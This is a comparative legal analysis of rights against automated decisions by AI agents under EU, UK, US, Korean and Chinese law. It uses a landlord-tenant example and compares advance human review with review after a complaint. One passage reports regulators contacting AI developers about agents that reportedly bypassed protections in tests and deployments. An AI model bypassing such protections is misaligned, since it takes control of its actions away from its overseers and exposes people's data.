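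Article 86 will not help many people soon. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the provisions postponed under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the rules that make recruitment and credit systems high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, and until then a deployer can reply that it doesn't have a high-risk system.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which campaigned for Article 86, wants official guidelines on it. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that they give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain one. The explanation should also let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority. A deployer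 would then have to tell a rejected applicant what its reviewer had done, even if the reviewer had spent only five seconds on her case.

### Stating a view and getting a review

The CJEU connected the explanation to Article 22's safeguards, because people who don't know the reasons for a decision can't properly express a view on it or contest it.

The tenant's reply also has to reach a person. The system she is complaining about includes the agent that handles the apartment block's mail. That agent might file her objection as a routine complaint and send a polite answer that repeats the decision. The landlord needs an address or phone number that bypasses the agent, and the notice should include it.

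The person who reviews the case needs information the agent lacked or ignored, such as the latest thermostat reading. For the rejected rental applicant, the screening firm may hold that information. The landlord's reviewer can reverse the rejection but can't check the address history behind her rating. The firm's reviewer can correct the rating, but the landlord still decides whether to offer her the flat. Since the SCHUFA judgment, the firm may owe her its own human review if landlords draw strongly on its ratings, but she would have to ask for both reviews.

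The right to contest a decision doesn't guarantee that it will change. If the reviewer agrees with the tenant, the landlord should withdraw the notice and correct the entry that lists her flat as empty, or the agent may use that entry again next month. Under the GDPR, the landlord must pass the correction on to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The landlord can't do this if the agent chose which services to use and kept no list of them.

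The AEPD says that using agents should not reduce people's rights, and that an agent's memory and logs must be built from the start to support those rights. It warns that outside services may keep the data in their own logs or in their own agents' memory. If the landlord refuses to change anything, the tenant can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

### Which company has to answer

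The AEPD's method for assigning roles is to ask what the relationship would be if an employee did the same job without an agent, then look for any extra processing the technology adds. Its cases show that a single agent can deal with services that have different roles.

| What the agent does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Asks for opening hours, without any link to a user | None under data protection law |
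| Has a text without personal data translated, and the service stores the context of that user's requests | Processor |
| Sends personal data to a service for storage or translation as part of the task | Processor |
| Gets an employee's billing details from a car rental agency | Separate controller |
| Sends a patient's treatment costs from a clinic to an insurer | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on another company's service | That company is a processor |

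If the service is a processor, the affected person can take her request to the company that uses it. If it is a separate controller, she has to approach it herself. In the AEPD's view, the controller must document the data flows and identify each outside party and its role. If the landlord does this in advance, it can tell the tenant who received her data. The landlord must also check whether a service reuses the data, for instance to retrain a language model.

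The law firm Bristows asks who the controller is when an agent chooses the purposes and means of processing as it works. It could be the developer who designed the agent or the company that gave it the task, and Bristows also asks what happens if another agent assigned the task. It observes that courts and authorities tend to pick the party best able to protect people, which would often be the developer because the developer can change the product for everyone.

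One option is joint control, in which developers, deployers and intermediaries share responsibility. Bristows notes that this avoids having to answer the question. It would still help the tenant, because the GDPR lets people exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers. Usually, though, the AEPD's approach seems sufficient. The landlord decided to collect rent and save heat and chose an agent to do it, so the purpose is still the landlord's even though the agent picks the steps.

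### Recorded by a neighbour's camera

Bystanders often have to make their demands to a private person instead of a company, and the GDPR does not apply to what individuals do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, people would have the duties of a controller just for keeping an address book.

The CJEU limited the household exemption in František Ryneš, C-212/13. Ryneš put up a camera after unknown people had attacked his family's home in the Czech Republic several times and broken its windows. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In October 2007 somebody broke another window, and the recording helped identify two suspects. One of them complained about the camera to the Czech data protection office, which fined Ryneš.

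In December 2014, the Court ruled that the household exemption is narrow and does not cover a camera directed at a public space from a private home (CJEU, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording*, 2014). The case concerned the law that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR kept the exemption. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš* explains that the GDPR applies as soon as a camera captures even part of a public space.

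The ruling did not make such cameras illegal. Owners can rely on their legitimate interest in protecting their property, health and family, and may not have to inform everyone they film if that would take disproportionate effort. A passer-by can ask for a copy of the footage or object to the recording, but the owner may have good reasons to continue.

Woods (2014) noted in *Bringing data protection home* that the judgment could affect other recording devices that individuals use in public. It would be hard to justify applying the law to a camera on a wall but not to one on a pair of glasses. A camera in a tenant's living room probably remains exempt, so a visiting friend can't use the GDPR against the tenant, but the company that supplies the camera service still has to comply.

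An agent makes this harder for both neighbours. If it names the people who pass, describes what they carry and stores the descriptions with an outside company, the camera's owner is now a controller who must answer requests about data he has never seen. The passer-by can't use Article 86 of the AI Act against him, because a private user is not a deployer.

### Messages in somebody else's mailbox

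A person who emails a friend doesn't know whether the friend has connected an agent to the mailbox. If so, the agent can read years of emails from people who never agreed to it. A friend who uses the agent for private mail is probably covered by the household exemption, so the sender has to direct any demands to the company behind the agent, whose name she doesn't know. If it is a work mailbox, the employer is the controller and she can direct them to the employer.

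On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU supervisor for a number of global technology companies, issued its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026). The regulator had raised concerns with those companies in the weeks before. The statement describes agents' access to email and direct messages as unprecedented in scale, and warns that the people at the other end of those messages are unlikely to know about it.

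Several of the companies had planned to train AI models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. After what the regulator calls extensive engagement, they clearly committed not to. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users, and a breach of the GDPR. Several companies also committed not to train on special category data, such as health data, though talks on that and other issues continue.

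The commitments matter most for people who don't use these services, since they have no account where they can switch training off. But the regulator did not name the companies, so nobody can check whether a particular assistant is covered. The statement also covers only training, so an agent may still read a friend's email about her illness, summarise it and store the summary in its memory. The regulator says it will keep assessing other data protection issues with agents and take further action on training if necessary.

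### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the idea of the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 paper of that name, she argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

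One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A control room lamp seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The valve was stuck open. Operators misread the situation, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the pilots to fly by hand. Elish argues that the design of the system made their mistakes likely, while the blame fell on the people closest to the accident.

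A property manager who approves forty notices between two phone calls is named on each approval, even though the landlord chose the AI agent, the approval screen and the workload.

Under data protection law, the tenant's claim is against the landlord, which is the controller. A manager who follows the landlord's instructions acts on its behalf. The landlord must comply with the GDPR and be able to demonstrate that it does, and it can't meet that duty by blaming an employee's click. The AI Act likewise places its duties on providers and deployers. Neither law prevents the landlord from disciplining the manager, which is a matter for employment law. A log that recorded what the screen showed and how many cases the manager had that afternoon would help him too.

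CIANum cautions that responsibility outside data protection law is still unclear. If an agent buys the wrong thing or emails the wrong person, it can be hard to tell whether the model, another agent, an outside service or the user caused the error. A private person who runs an agent at home has no employer to take responsibility.

### Compensation and defective products

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for financial or other harm that a breach of the regulation caused them. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the CJEU ruled that a breach alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. If several controllers or processors are responsible for the same harm, each owes the person the full amount, so the person doesn't have to work out how much of the harm each one caused. Whichever pays in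 full can recover the others' shares from them. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from the controller's instructions.

She still has to prove a breach and the harm that followed. Even where Article 22 doesn't apply, she could argue that the landlord broke the accuracy principle by recording an occupied flat as empty.

The EU abandoned its planned directive on AI liability in 2025, as CIANum notes. That leaves national law and the revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they weren't at fault, and courts can order them to disclose evidence. In technically complex cases, a court may presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

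The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. If the agent was defective and the cold flat turned the tenant's flu into pneumonia, she could have a claim against the software firm. A wrongful notice or a leaked message would not be enough by itself. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier agents remain under rules from 1985, which don't clearly treat software as a product.

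## How rules outside the European Union treat human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but Parliament has since replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. If the apartment block were in Leeds, the landlord could probably let the agent send formal notices that nobody had read. California, Colorado, South Korea and China have their own rules, which differ most in what happens once a person takes part in the decision. In California, the rules may then no longer apply, while in Colorado they apparently still do.

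### What UK law now allows

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* notes that the new articles came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. It describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

An organisation in the UK can now make a significant decision about someone without human involvement on almost any legal basis, including its own legitimate interests. As in the EU, a decision is significant if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a separate basis that covers listed purposes such as preventing crime and doesn't require it to weigh its interests against the person's. If it relies on ordinary legitimate interests, it must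 still do that weighing.

In return, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are usually the main protection in the UK, whereas EU law has similar ones in addition to a restriction on automated decisions. The organisation would notify the tenant of flat 14 of the decision first, and a human would intervene afterwards if she asked.

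A stricter rule still applies to decisions based even partly on special category data, such as health data. The organisation needs explicit consent covering all the personal data it uses for the decision. Without that consent, it needs a reason of substantial public interest and either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it.

An agent can cross this line without anyone noticing. If it infers that the tenant is ill and sends the notice now because she is unlikely to catch up on the rent, the landlord has probably broken the law, even though the notice would have been lawful without that inference.

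### Three standards in one Act

For most organisations, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A manager who relies entirely on an agent's rating of a tenant therefore has a weaker claim to meaningful involvement than one who starts from the rent ledger.

The police have their own version of the rules, which covers only decisions with adverse effects. A force can leave out the four safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime or protecting national security, but it must then have a person meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect may never learn that this happened, so the protection depends on how well forces supervise their own staff.

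For the intelligence services, the standard is much lower. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who could have objected but never looked at the case would meet the standard.

Ministers can also issue regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, stating whether particular cases involve a human meaningfully. They could use this power to rule out five-second approvals or to accept hurried checks. They can add safeguards as well.

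### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), an organisation should consider together whether there is a decision, whether it is significant and whether it is solely automated, because a mistake about whether there is a decision can lead to a mistake about whether it is solely automated. For example, if an agent picks 5 of 200 job applicants for a recruiter to interview, the recruiter is involved in choosing who gets the job, but the agent alone rejects the other 195.

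In the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) draft guidance, the term "significant decision" covers a broad range of automated decisions. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* mentions recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating, and prices that change with the customer. Many companies wouldn't think of either as a decision about a person.

The ICO asks whether someone can exercise "real influence" over a decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it (ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*). According to Inside Privacy, designing or building the system doesn't count, because that happens before there is a decision to influence. This is a problem for the idea that people should oversee agents mainly by setting their terms in advance. A landlord who writes careful rules for an agent may prevent more errors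 than one who skims each notice, but the agent's notices would still count as solely automated.

Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automation in recruitment were likely making solely automated decisions, as Chambers and Partners report in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Employers who don't realise they are doing this won't offer the safeguards, and the new law gives applicants little other protection.

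ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow, and the ICO will take it into account when enforcing the law. UK organisations have therefore spent ten months under the new articles without settled guidance on what "meaningful" human involvement requires.

### The ICO turns to agents

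The ICO's January 2026 report on agents set out early thinking and is not guidance, as the ICO's *Next steps* makes clear. It identified a difficulty for a system that relies on people intervening later. Agents make many small decisions on the way to a goal, which leaves fewer chances for a person to step in meaningfully, and as organisations gradually reduce oversight, harm may continue for longer before anyone notices. The ICO also thought that members of the public were unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent themselves, so suppliers have to do much of that work before they sell one.

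By October the ICO had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections, according to *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (Stan, 2026). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

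On the same day, 8 October, the ICO opened a call for evidence that ran until 20 November. The 37-page document creates no binding duties, but it shows how the regulator currently reads the law and will inform the statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). According to Rijo's later article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), the call makes 30 requests for evidence. Five concern automated decisions, including how logs can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages. Others cover tamper-evident records that identify the agent behind each action, and summaries of what an agent did and whose data it used.

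Those records matter more in the UK than in the EU. If a person reviews a decision only after a complaint, they have to reconstruct what the agent did. A tenant also can't contest a decision she hasn't heard about.

### California and Colorado

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making. They apply only to decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare, according to PYMNTS.

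Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, these regulations define human involvement. Under the definition quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A property manager who sees only the agent's note that flat 14 is empty fails the second requirement. But the definition sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and a reviewer can meet all three requirements and still miss most errors.

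These rules do not apply to a business that meets the definition. An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions. The agency deleted those words in May 2025 after broad criticism. They could have protected a rental applicant if a human letting agent gave heavy weight to the applicant's rating.

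Where the rules apply, the business must give notice beforehand, let people opt out and explain on request how it used the technology. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Many businesses can therefore choose whether to have a human make the decision for people who opt out or review the system's decision on appeal. The agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules.

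These rules wouldn't help much in the apartment block. A formal notice starts a process that may end a lease, but doesn't itself deny anyone housing. California's privacy law also covers only businesses that are large, such as those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, or that trade in personal data on a large scale. A company with one block of sixty flats is probably too small to be covered.

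In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it, and a federal magistrate judge suspended its enforcement, according to LawFuel. The legislature then replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

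Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps requirements for notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must also adopt disclosure rules by the day the law takes effect.

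The new Colorado law is lighter than its predecessor, as lawyers say, but it applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, so a company apparently can't avoid it just by having a person make the final choice. On this point it goes further than California's rules and Article 22. How much further depends on how courts and the attorney general interpret "materially". As of December 2026, nobody in either state can rely on these rights yet.

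### South Korea and China

Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. If a person refuses, the organisation must stop applying the decision or have a human process the case again, unless it has a legitimate reason not to.

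The right to refuse has large exceptions. It doesn't apply if the organisation processes the data with the person's consent, under a specific law, or because a contract requires it. The contract exception would often apply to a tenant, but she could still ask for an explanation. Organisations must also publish the criteria and procedures they use for automated decisions. The Act doesn't define how much human involvement puts a decision outside the article. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces the Act.

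South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires companies that supply or use "high-impact" AI, such as AI used in hiring or loan decisions, to have people manage and supervise it. This is closer to the EU AI Act than to the GDPR, because the duty doesn't depend on anyone objecting. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 2021. Article 24 lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and refuse to let an organisation decide solely by automated means. The article has no exception for contracts or consent, so as written its right to refuse is stronger than South Korea's. But it doesn't specify what the human who replaces the system has to do, so a landlord could comply by having a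 clerk confirm the same result.

Article 24 also requires automated decisions to be fair and bars companies from using them to charge customers unreasonably different prices. A customer who gets a worse price doesn't have to show that no human was involved. Organisations must carry out an impact assessment before using personal information for automated decisions. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement, and people can also sue if an organisation rejects their request.

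### Türkiye and the Council of Europe

Türkiye's data protection law lets people object to an unfavourable result that comes exclusively from automated analysis. The country's data protection authority published guidance on AI agents in March 2026. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the authority wants organisations to define in advance what data an agent may access, what it may do and at which stages a person can intervene. It also warns that when several agents work together, it may be impossible to tell which one made a decision or where a person could have intervened.

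The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written two relevant treaties. Its modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless their views are taken into consideration. This right is closer to the UK's safeguards than to a ban. People can also ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results affect them. The treaty needs 38 ratifications to take effect, and at the end of 2025 it was a few short.

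The other treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024 but wasn't in force at the end of 2025 either. It requires states to ensure adequate oversight of AI and effective safeguards for people whose human rights it significantly affects, but leaves them to decide how and gives them some choice in how they apply it to private companies. Neither treaty by itself would give the tenant of flat 14 a reviewer, because each state must write the rules she could use against her landlord.

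### The rules side by side

| Law | What triggers it | What human involvement does | What the person can demand | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, in force since February 2026 | A significant, solely automated decision | Takes the decision outside the rule if meaningful | Information, a hearing, human intervention, a way to contest | ICO and courts |
| California, compliance from January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human in listed decisions | Takes the decision outside the rule if it meets the three-part definition | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Privacy agency and attorney general |
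| Colorado, from January 2027 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Apparently doesn't take the decision outside the rule | Notice and human review | Attorney general |
| South Korea, in force since March 2024 | A fully automated decision with significant effects | Takes the decision outside the rule, but the Act sets no standard | An explanation, and sometimes refusal or human reprocessing | Personal Information Protection Commission |
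| China, in force since November 2021 | An automated decision with a major influence on someone's interests | Ends the right to refuse, but the law sets no standard | An explanation, and refusal of a solely automated decision | Cyberspace Administration and courts |

### Review before the decision or after it

One argument for the UK's approach is that it saves time and money. In its draft guidance, the ICO expects automated decisions to be faster and more consistent, and to help small companies grow. The evidence on human reviewers provides a better argument. If people who check every case miss many of the errors, requiring those checks gives less protection than it seems to. A reviewer who sees only contested cases has more time for each one, and the affected person supplies the information that the system lacked.

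The argument against relying on review after a decision is that the harm comes before the review. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the harm from a wrong decision often falls on the person rather than the organisation that made it. A benefit claimant whom a system wrongly flags may lose income while officials investigate, and can't switch to another provider. Many people also won't ask for a review.

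In the example of 1,000 decisions about formal notices, 50 were wrong. Advance review left 39 errors, including 20 wrongful notices. Suppose instead that the agent sends its notices without advance review, and a reviewer looks only at cases where the tenant complains. Because these tenants give their side, the reviewer corrects 80% of the wrongful notices they complain about.

| Wrongly notified tenants who complain | Notices corrected | Errors left |
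|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 4 | 46 |
| 14 of 50 | about 11 | about 39 |
| 40 of 50 | 32 | 18 |

Later review matches advance review if 28% of the wrongly notified tenants complain, and does much better if most of them do. It also takes far less staff time than advance review, which takes 25 hours for 1,000 notices at 90 seconds each. But all 50 wrongful notices reach tenants, compared with 20 under advance review, and some tenants may move out before anyone corrects the mistake. The calculation also leaves out tenants who complain about a justified notice and win. A late correction may be good enough when someone is refused a phone contract, but it often isn't when someone's home is threatened.

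No evidence yet shows which approach leaves people better off. The UK's new articles are ten months old, and there was no good baseline to compare them with. According to the ICO, only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. The true share is probably higher, because many employers didn't recognise their own automated decisions. The ICO expects its guidance to have a net benefit, but that forecast doesn't compare the new law with the old one.

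In a government survey that the ICO cites, 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. That is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often such decisions cause harm. A useful comparison of the EU and UK rules would need the number of automated decisions, the share that people contest, the share that reviewers overturn and the time this takes. Neither the EU nor the UK version of the GDPR requires organisations to publish those figures.
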